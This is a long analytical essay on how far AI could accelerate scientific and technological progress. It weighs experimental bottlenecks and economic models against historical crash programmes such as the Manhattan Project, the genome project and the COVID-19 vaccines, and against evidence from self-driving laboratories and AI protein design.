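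Yudkowsky and Soares write that a fast thinker could run many complicated tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. This works only when all the options are known at the start, as with testing several nutrient broths ahead of time.

A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, applies this worry to their own forecast. As the research workforce grows, it first does the work that is easiest to do in parallel, until almost everything left has to wait for an experiment. The note models this by making the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold rise in effort makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this version "the case no longer seems clear".

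The note overstates its case. Technology reaches 13 times its old growth rate only at the end of the decade, when effort has finished rising. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about seven times the old rate over the ten years, which gives 70 years of progress. The note also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, represented by φ. This term does not cancel here, because returns to effort diminish differently from those on the ordinary path. Including it at the note's own value leaves between 35 and 40 years of progress. Nobody has shown that research follows a logarithm rather than a power of effort. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the range of effort that economists have observed, but the forecast depends on which one continues beyond that range.

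Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a searcher that picks hypotheses to test from a pool in which most are useless. Even a searcher that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. In the simulation, intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis, not how long a test takes or how many can run together. The result suggests that better guessing alone can speed research up only so much, but it does not show whether a clever enough researcher would find faster tests.

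### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei approaches the same problem by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He borrows the idea from economics, where the marginal return to pilots is low if an air force is short of planes, because hiring more pilots gains it little. In biology, he thinks the main limits are the speed of the physical world, the shortage of clean data and the complexity of living things, with the rules for human trials adding further delay.

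He expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, for instance by developing cell cultures for experiments that now require live animals. That is, he expects the elasticity of substitution to rise over time.

His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years relies on the assumption that talent limits major discoveries. He gives three reasons. First, the same few researchers tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Third, the successful projects were often small and poorly funded.

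These are reasonable points, but they come from looking back at successes. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many odd features of bacteria, and most of the others have not led to anything useful. A cleverer biologist might have picked it out at once, or might have needed to test hundreds of similar ideas first.

Amodei doubts that a century of biology could fit into one year, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are compatible if research needs only a few slow rounds in sequence and almost everything else can happen in parallel. Five successive one-year rounds would take five years regardless of how many laboratories were working.

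The thousand-year version, however, could be right only if very little of the later centuries' work depended on the earlier centuries'. The history of biology gives little support for that, since gene editing needed DNA sequencing, and sequencing needed the discovery of DNA's structure. Amodei's case therefore depends on the length of the longest chain of experiments that must be done in sequence. His main forecast allows for a chain of moderate length, but the thousand-year version doesn't.

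In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objects that Amodei seems to assume AI stays at roughly the level of the smartest humans for the whole period, only faster. In a footnote on this point, Amodei accepts that AI will probably be used to build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns.

### Getting more from each experiment

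Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they think people overestimate how much experiments would slow it down, because better thinking reduces the need for them. An AI might realise that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might order one bacterium that makes many drugs from a laboratory, instead of ordering each drug separately. It might also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

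Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity. Astronomers first tested Einstein's theory on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a wait of about eight years, but they think it delayed nothing, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They also point to space probes, which are so expensive to launch that engineers plan far more carefully than software developers do and include as many instruments as they can.

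General relativity is about the most favourable case possible, because it makes exact predictions from a few principles and astronomers had been measuring planets for centuries. A theory of why a drug damages some patients' livers has no such equations, and the relevant measurements may not exist yet. People can get by with fewer experiments when they have to, as they do with space probes, but engineers still have to wait years for a probe to reach Saturn.

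Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods. This supports their claim that clever people work to remove bottlenecks, but it also shows that doing so can take many years.

Their position holds only if the elasticity of substitution is well above 1 in the fields that matter, or if the number of rounds keeps falling as intelligence rises. They describe plausible ways this could happen but don't estimate how much time these would save in total.

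### Where experiments set the pace

Many working scientists expect a much smaller speedup. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman argues that what holds back most biomedical research is the time needed to grow cells, transport samples and find patients with rare characteristics, which takes years, rather than searching the literature, generating hypotheses or analysing data. If these slow steps take up most of a project's time, Amdahl's law leaves little for AI to speed up.

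Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, argues that AI can repeat the whole software development cycle thousands of times because almost every stage happens inside a computer, whereas testing a drug or a chip is a physical process.

The view that experiments set the pace of research assumes both that thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution clearly below 1, and that the supply of experiments will grow slowly. The second assumption gets less attention and may be the weaker one. A low elasticity severely limits progress only while the supply of experiments stays near its present level, and AI that can design and run laboratory robots would give investors a strong reason to build more of these robots.

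Even if research can be sped up only a little, the effects could be large. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's level after 150 years.

### Whether slow fields hold back the average

MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer the bottleneck argument by saying that overall progress depends on the average rate across fields, not the slowest one. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, they argue, the world could get a century of progress in a decade from mathematics, computer science, economic theory and biology done by simulation.

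If progress means the number of discoveries, this is correct, because a tenfold increase in theorems counts in full even if nobody cures a disease. But their model measures technology by total factor productivity, and takes both its parameters and its 1.25 percent baseline from productivity data. In an economy, advances in one field are often worth little without advances in others, so the average can behave quite differently.

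Suppose that half of technology, measured by spending, begins to improve by 25 percent a year, twenty times the usual rate, while the other half continues at 1.25 percent. The simple average of the two rates is more than ten times the old rate. After a decade, the fast half is 9.3 times better and the slow half 1.13 times better. With an elasticity of 1 between the two halves, overall productivity rises 3.2-fold, which is about 95 years of ordinary progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, it only doubles, which is about 57 years of progress. If workers can move to the slow half, the gain is about 73 years. The reply is therefore strong at an elasticity of 1 and much weaker below that. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly acknowledge the problem when they say in a note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy because it has become more productive.

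Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how strong the second effect could be. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

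Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, perfecting it would raise output by about 2 percent. They estimate that all the thinking people do at work makes up a third of the economy. Perfecting that would raise output by 50 percent at the same elasticity, or by less than 20 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. These gains are one-off and exclude any new technology that the extra thinking would produce.

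Some evidence suggests that uneven progress has slowed growth before. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) argue that an industry's ability to innovate depends on innovation among its suppliers. For example, a maker of electric cars gains little from better electronics while batteries remain poor. They estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if productivity growth had been as even across industries as it was from 1977 to 1987.

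*Comment on "Bottlenecks"* points out that Acemoglu and colleagues' account does not address the main turning points since the Second World War, such as the slowdown of the early 1970s and the recovery of the mid-1990s. That leaves the size of the effect in doubt. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes their testable prediction that overall productivity should take off quickly if the lagging industries catch up.

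Charles Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which model the automation of both research and production, behave similarly. If automation continues at its past pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The figures are preliminary, and the estimates of past automation come from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

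Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to such weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. But some optimists accept the weak-link framework and disagree about the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones assumes. Bayesian Investor and Jones therefore disagree about what share of essential tasks will still need people in 2040.

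## Crash programmes and sudden budget increases

Governments have several times tried to speed up research by spending heavily and treating it as urgent. Because money hardly limited research for a while, these attempts are the nearest thing to a test of how much it is limited by equipment, experiments and steps that must happen in order.

### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. President Roosevelt approved the full American bomb programme on December 28, 1942, and the first bomb exploded in a test on July 16, 1945, about two and a half years later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million.

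An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of four production methods was best, so they recommended pushing ahead with all four, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010). They dropped one, the centrifuge, in November because the test models kept failing from vibration. They decided to take the other three straight from the laboratory to full-size plants, although the chemical company DuPont later built a small pilot plant for plutonium.

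Working in parallel saved the time it would have taken to find the best method first. The plants were much harder to speed up. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 percent of the money went to producing uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, received 4 percent. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* reports that there was not enough material for bombs until mid-1945.

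Skipping the pilot plants saved time, but the project lost some of it to repairs. Workers broke ground on the first uranium plant in February 1943, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted its first unit working by July. When the unit started up that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets short-circuited, and Groves shut it down in December. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

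The plutonium bomb is a clear case of one step having to wait for another. Los Alamos planned to set off the bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that reactors would also produce plutonium-240, which could start the chain reaction too early, but nobody could measure how much until a reactor was running. The pilot reactor started up in November 1943, and its first samples reached Los Alamos the following spring. In July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, a harder design in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The laboratory was able to test an implosion bomb just a year later, partly because a group there had already been studying the design.

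The best comparison for the American atomic bomb programme is with the next two countries to build a bomb, because no country has built its first at a normal peacetime pace. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme in August 1945, and Britain took almost six from its decision in January 1947 to build a bomb. That makes the American programme roughly 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast. The United States was far richer, but the other two knew from the start that a bomb would work, and Soviet spies had obtained the American design.

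### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. It finished in April 2003, more than two years early, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project FAQ*. It went only 1.2 times as fast as planned.

The plan already relied on sequencing becoming far cheaper. Reading one letter cost around $10 in 1990. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* lists American spending of $86.7 million that year, enough to read about nine million letters. At that pace the genome would have taken 350 years. By 2002 the cost had fallen by a factor of 110, to about nine cents a letter, halving every 21 months or so. Annual spending had risen fivefold, so a year's budget could buy about 550 times as much sequencing as in 1990.

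This is why the project spent its early years mainly mapping the chromosomes and improving its methods, and did most of the sequencing near the end. A much larger budget in 1990 would have paid for a lot of sequencing that laboratories could do for a hundredth of the price a decade later.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project was cutting DNA into large pieces, working out where each belonged, and then sequencing them. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and have computers fit the fragments together. Within months the public project brought its completion date forward to 2003, and it later brought its rough draft forward to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

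The public project adopted a faster schedule soon after it acquired a rival, which suggests that some of the delay was avoidable. But both sides were also installing new automated sequencing machines, and the public project's output rose about eightfold in eight months after they arrived in 1999. American spending rose by only 4 percent that year and 14 percent the next, although Britain's Wellcome Trust had doubled its contribution. Celera also used the public project's data, so its record does not show how fast a company could have done the work alone.

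The last part of the genome took much longer. The draft had many thousands of gaps, which took nearly three more years to close. Even the finished version left out about 8 percent of the genome. Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive, and scientists completed the sequence only in 2022, with machines that could read much longer stretches.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines came closer to a tenfold acceleration than either of these projects. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and the United States authorised Moderna's vaccine 342 days later. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, and vaccines usually took a decade or more.

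| Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the genetic sequence for the vaccine | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
| Making the first batch and preparing the first trial | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large trial | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |
| Further data, review and authorisation | November 16 to December 18 | 32 |

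Designing the vaccine took two days, less than 1 percent of the total development time, so an AI that designed it instantly would have made it available two days sooner.

Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps that are normally done in sequence. Vaccine developers normally test safety in a few dozen people (phase 1), then study a few hundred (phase 2) and finally thousands (phase 3), pausing between phases to study the results. The US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) examined six vaccines supported by the American government. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 data and prepare for phase 3, which would normally have taken it six months. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They ran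 those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from similar vaccines.

Phase 3 was harder to shorten. Moderna took until late October to recruit about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom got a placebo. It then had to wait for people to fall ill. If 0.5 percent of the 15,000 people on placebo catch the disease each month, the trial records about 75 cases a month and reaches its target of 151 in two months. At a tenth of that infection rate, it would need 20 months, or ten times as many volunteers to finish in two. Moderna had planned its first analysis at 53 cases, but infections were rising so fast that it had 95 by mid-November. Ninety were in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 94 percent of cases.

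The severity of the pandemic therefore helped to speed up the trial. By contrast, the Zika epidemic a few years earlier faded before trials could establish whether vaccines worked. Even with unlimited infections, phase 3 of the pandemic vaccine trial would have needed about three months, because the two doses were four weeks apart and regulators wanted a median of two months' safety data after the second. A full licence normally requires at least six months' safety data.

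Companies started manufacturing the vaccines before the results were in, and the government took on much of the financial risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing them. Even so, companies had released only 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, against an overall goal of 300 million. Staff at one factory told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

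The 342 days also exclude the earlier research that made such a quick design possible. If that research is counted from 2005, the vaccine took 15 years. Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. After outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, other scientists found a way to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies, which they published in 2017. Moderna was already working on a MERS vaccine with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

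Results also varied within the programme. By the end of January 2021, regulators had authorised two of the six vaccines, while another had not yet entered phase 3. The companies faced the same emergency and had the same very generous funder, so the difference must have come mostly from their technologies, experience and luck.

### Doubling the NIH budget

The atomic bomb, genome and vaccine programmes each had a definite end point, but Congress has also raised spending across a whole area of science. Between 1998 and 2003, it increased the NIH budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a rise of 66 percent after adjusting for the growing cost of biomedical research.

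In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found no dramatic rise in high-quality research after the budget increase. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at close to its pre-1999 rate. That is only weak evidence of failure, since papers are a poor measure of discoveries and new laboratories take years to produce results. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody can be certain whether a slower increase would have achieved more.

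Their main argument concerns adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. Economists often assume that these rise with the square of the growth rate, so expanding by 60 percent in one year would cost 3,600 units (60²), while five yearly steps of 12 percent would cost 720 (5 × 12²), a fifth as much. Laboratories that all hire at once compete for the same trained people and equipment, so some of the new money only pushes up prices.

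The larger problems came when the growth stopped. Suppose a field has 1,000 research posts, 4 percent of its researchers leave each year, and its budget grows by 10 percent a year for five years. In the fifth year it hires about 205 people, 146 for new posts and 59 as replacements. If the budget then stays level, it hires only about 64 the next year. Hiring falls by more than two-thirds without any budget cut, just as the students attracted by the boom are finishing their training.

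The actual budget fell 10.9 percent from 2004 to 2007 after adjusting for research costs, or nearly 4 percent a year, a rate that in the example would bring hiring almost to zero. NIH made 20 percent fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003. Researchers applied more often, and by 2007 they were submitting about two proposals for each award, which took time away from research. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that the competition also made them more cautious about what they proposed.

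Young scientists suffered most. In American biomedicine, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the laboratory work while they wait for a chance to run their own labs. The doubling created many more of these junior positions, but not enough permanent ones for everyone who trained in them. Scientists aged 35 or younger received 22 percent of NIH's main research grants in 1980 and 3 percent in 2005. The decline began long before the doubling, but the additional money did not reverse it.

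Using AI systems as researchers would avoid part of this problem, because developers can copy a trained model and run fewer copies when demand falls. Their experiments would still need laboratory buildings, instruments and technicians, and expanding those quickly would cost more than expanding them slowly, for the same reasons.

### Campaigns that fell short

In December 1971, President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began what became known as the war on cancer. He had asked for the kind of concentrated effort that split the atom and put people on the moon, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in six years, to about $815 million.

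The campaign produced useful science but no general cure, and it missed its goal by decades. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Treatments for childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer improved greatly.

The bomb programme differed from the cancer programme mostly in what scientists already knew. By the time Roosevelt approved the full bomb programme, physicists had a working theory of fission and had just produced a controlled chain reaction. In 1971, biologists did not know what made a cell cancerous, and they did not find the first mutated gene behind a human cancer until 1982. Cancer also turned out to be many diseases, so there was no single problem to solve.

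The United States spent heavily on energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. From 1975 to 1980, spending averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, as much as the Apollo moon programme and more than the Manhattan Project's $4 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that most people consider the energy programme less successful than the other two. It points out that the programme had several goals, some of them in conflict, and that its inventions had to sell, whereas the government was the only customer for a bomb or a moon rocket and cared much less about the price. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support alternatives to oil, closed in 1986 after oil prices had dropped.

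Failed crash programmes are easy to overlook when people call for "a Manhattan Project" for a new problem. Unlike the COVID-19 vaccines, an HIV vaccine has not followed quickly from a major research effort. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, but more than four decades later none has been approved. HIV mutates very quickly, and almost nobody's immune system clears it, so researchers have had no example of successful immunity to copy. Averaging the speed-ups from only the atomic bomb, the human genome and the COVID-19 vaccines would therefore give a far too optimistic estimate for a problem chosen at random.

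### The cost to other research

Even the successful programmes were fast partly because they took priority over other work. Groves obtained a high priority for scarce materials, and the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind magnets when copper was short. Physicists left their university research, which contributed to the wartime dip in scientific publications. During the pandemic, vaccine makers took over factory capacity from other products, and the government ordered suppliers to serve them first under 18 contracts.

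A country cannot give every project priority over the others. In its peak year the Manhattan Project used about 0.4 percent of American GDP. The United States now spends around 3.5 percent of GDP on all its research and development, so nine programmes of that size would use all of it. Comparing the Apollo and Artemis moon programmes gives a rough idea of how much money slower progress saves. Dreier (2026) calculates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Artemis, the current American programme to return to the moon, should reach its first landing for about $105 billion, but it has not landed anyone nine years after it began. Part of the saving comes from technology that Apollo did not have.

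Crash programmes are good evidence that some delays can be avoided, such as a six-month pause between trials or a schedule that nobody had reason to shorten. However, their speed is weak evidence that all of science could run at the same pace for a decade, because even if AI supplied the researchers, a hundred urgent projects would have to compete for the same factories and trial volunteers.

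## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials

How much an experiment can be sped up depends on what takes the time. A better laboratory doesn't make cells divide faster. But time is also lost while samples are in the post, researchers queue for instruments, and many laboratories are empty at night. Money, robots and better planning can shorten these delays.

### How long experiments take

The table gives typical latencies. Those for clinical trials are the US Food and Drug Administration's general estimates.

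| Experiment | Typical time to a result | What takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a million human cells from one | 3 weeks | Cell division |
| Breeding one generation of mice | 10 weeks | Pregnancy and growth |
| Testing whether a chemical causes cancer in rats | over 2 years | Waiting for tumours |
| Damp-heat test of a solar panel | 6 weeks | Slow chemical damage |
| Making a batch of advanced chips | 3 months or more | Hundreds of steps, and waiting for machines |
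| X-ray measurement at a particle accelerator | a few days, after months of waiting | Queue |
| Observation with the James Webb Space Telescope | hours, after 9 to 20 months of waiting | Queue |
| Phase 1 trial | several months | Recruiting and observing patients |
| Phase 2 trial | several months to 2 years | Recruiting and observing patients |
| Phase 3 trial | 1 to 4 years | Recruiting and observing patients |

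Growing one cell into a million takes about 20 doublings. Many human cell lines double about once a day, so they need about 20 days. The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes and reach a million cells in under seven hours. Fast reproduction is one reason biologists study bacteria, yeast and flies when they can, although the results may not hold for people.

Engineers shorten ageing tests with heat. As a rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature. By this rule, a solar panel at 85 °C ages about 64 times as fast as one at 25 °C, so the usual 1,000-hour test is equivalent to roughly seven years at 25 °C. But heat can cause faults that would never appear on a roof, and the test misses other kinds of damage, such as that from sunlight.

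Most of the delay at large shared instruments comes from waiting for time on them. In the 2024 round of applications for the Webb telescope, astronomers requested about nine times as many hours as were available. Accelerator beam time is also limited, as DeBardeleben notes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). If AI multiplied the number of telescope proposals by ten, the number of available hours would stay the same, and about 89 proposals would be rejected for every one accepted. A second telescope would add hours, but some observations would still take years. To confirm that a planet passes in front of its star once a year, astronomers usually want to see it pass three times, which takes at least two years.

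Silicon wafers spend much of their time in the chip factory waiting for machines. Manufacturers can rush an urgent batch through, but only by making other batches wait longer.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic system that took six months, including shipping delays, to design, make and test proteins. Its builders estimated that better planning would have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks, so more than nine-tenths of the time may have been avoidable.

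A delay that seems to come from nature may come from the method used. In another case that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected, a materials laboratory cut the time for sintering (heating a powder until it fuses) from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes.

### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory removes many of the avoidable delays. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to two robots that King helped build. Adam, described in 2009, proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes and was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Eve, described in 2015, screened possible drugs.

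The speed-ups in the table come from the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues.

| System | Result | Baseline | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot for chemistry | 688 experiments in 8 days | Half a day per experiment by hand | about 40 |
| Robot that picks bacterial colonies | 2,000 colonies an hour | Picking by hand | over 20 |
| Robot that makes nerve-targeting compounds | 20 compounds in 72 hours | 120 hours by hand | 1.7 |
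| Protein engineering system | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 |
| Emerald Cloud Lab, data | 24 hours | 3 months | 90 |
| Emerald Cloud Lab, published paper | 1 year | 1.96 years | 2 |

The mobile robot's speedup depends heavily on how fast a human chemist is assumed to work. At half a day each, 688 experiments would take a chemist 344 days, so the robot was 43 times as fast. But the robot handled 16 samples at a time, and a chemist who could also process 16 in half a day would finish in 21.5 days, making the robot only 2.7 times as fast. Few chemists could keep up that pace, so a fair figure lies somewhere in between. As Hebenstreit and colleagues note, such robots gain mainly by running samples in parallel and working around the clock. This increases throughput much more than it shortens each experiment.

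The review also lists a hundredfold speed-up for the same robot. That figure is based on an assumed rate of 1,000 experiments in five days, more than twice the robot's actual rate.

Emerald, a company that runs experiments for customers by remote control, supplied its own numbers, so they deserve some suspicion. Even by those numbers, getting data 90 times faster leads to papers only twice as fast.

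DeBardeleben thinks self-driving laboratories help most where researchers can standardise samples, procedures and instruments, and much less with fieldwork or one-off observations. King adds that people still choose the questions, materials and permitted actions in nearly all of these laboratories, and that the systems rarely invent a new kind of experiment.

Several of the most prominent AI systems of 2025 and 2026 improved the choice of experiments but left much of the laboratory work to people. King's comparison includes two from 2026, Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, which propose biomedical experiments and interpret the results. In 2025 researchers published the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the COVID-19 virus. Two bound better to recent variants.

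### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the best-known self-driving laboratory and the most disputed. In November 2023, its researchers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. It ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

The robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in characteristic patterns, and software compared the measured pattern with the pattern expected for the target material.

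In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. They thought the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and that chemists already knew the rest.

Much of Leeman and colleagues' argument is about disorder. The software predicted crystals in which each element has its own regular positions. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

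VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the work but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. His team then reanalysed the data manually. In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of the 40 successes the software had reported and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of laboratory robots, gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

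The reanalysis, which outside reviewers checked, contradicts the claim that most of the identifications were wrong. But the team gave up the claim that mattered most for the pace of discovery. Synthesizing two compounds a day is fast, but nobody knows how many of them were discoveries. It took more than two years to agree on a corrected count of the compounds the robots had made in 17 days.

### Cutting a three-year project to four months

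Hebenstreit and colleagues asked how speed-ups like these would affect a whole project. They searched the literature up to March 2025 and found 20 speed-up factors in 16 publications, 8 for thinking and 12 for physical work.

Five of the eight factors for thinking are between 1.3 and 3, and come mostly from people who used AI to help with tasks such as writing or coding. The other three are between 130 and 225, and come from software that did the whole task. In one case, an AI agent took five minutes to find which genes were more active in one sample than in another. Two university facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for this job.

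For physical work, 8 of the 12 factors are 20 or higher, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Two of the eight are projections, one is Emerald's own claim, one is an anecdote about a PhD student, and two are for the same mobile robot.

From these clusters, Hebenstreit and colleagues chose a factor of 2 for current AI. For a future AI that does expert research almost unsupervised, they chose 100 for thinking and 25 for physical work. Their formula is a version of Amdahl's law:

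total time = compressible time / speed-up factor + non-compressible time

The last term is time that no technology can shorten, such as the weeks a tumour takes to grow. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of physical work, 3 of which are non-compressible. If only the thinking gets 100 times faster, the project takes

24/100 + 12 = 12.2 months

If the physical work also gets 25 times faster, it takes

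24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The table gives the other combinations, in months.

| | Physical work as now | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The whole project becomes ten times faster. The three fixed months, which were 8 percent of the original project, are now 83 percent of what is left, and the project would be only 12 times faster even if everything else took no time. The exact speed-up factors therefore matter less than they seem to. Lowering both to 10 lengthens the project to 6.3 months, and doubling the fixed time to six months has about the same effect (6.5 months). But three months is an assumption, and the fixed time differs enormously between projects. A cancer test in rats would add more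 than two years.

Hebenstreit and colleagues then surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led projects published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. The projects took 72 months on average, including about 20 months of experiments. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up of experiments was too high an estimate, and all seven who answered thought the same of a hundredfold speed-up in experimental design. But most called the 25-fold figure only a "moderate" overestimate, so they might accept a factor of ten.

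The eight researchers disagreed about how much biological and physical time limits would slow research. Three called these limits crucial, while one called them insignificant. Their answers probably depended on what they study. One said that taking blood from 200 people needs a certain amount of time, and another had studied the effect of a treatment three months later. All eight thought that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. They know what took time in their own projects, but eight people are too few to settle the question.

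Their timelines also show a problem with the formula, which counts time spent waiting for ethics committees and journals as thinking time. These waits took 22 percent of the time in the survey. If they took the same share of the 36-month project and did not get shorter, the project would last about 11 months instead of 3.6.

On the other hand, Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out ways of needing fewer experiments, which could make their estimates too low.

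### Choosing better experiments

If a fraction p of the candidates work, finding one that does takes 1/p tests on average. Raising p can therefore speed up the search as much as a large increase in the rate of testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, several of them important in disease. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped pick candidates, which the company Onava made and tested. Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their targets, a hit rate of 10.9 percent, or about nine tests per success. At a hit rate of one in a thousand, finding as many would have taken about 35,000 tests.

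Results varied widely around the average. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another. The hit rate was much higher when the model started from nanobodies that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, and 70 percent of the 182 new versions bound.

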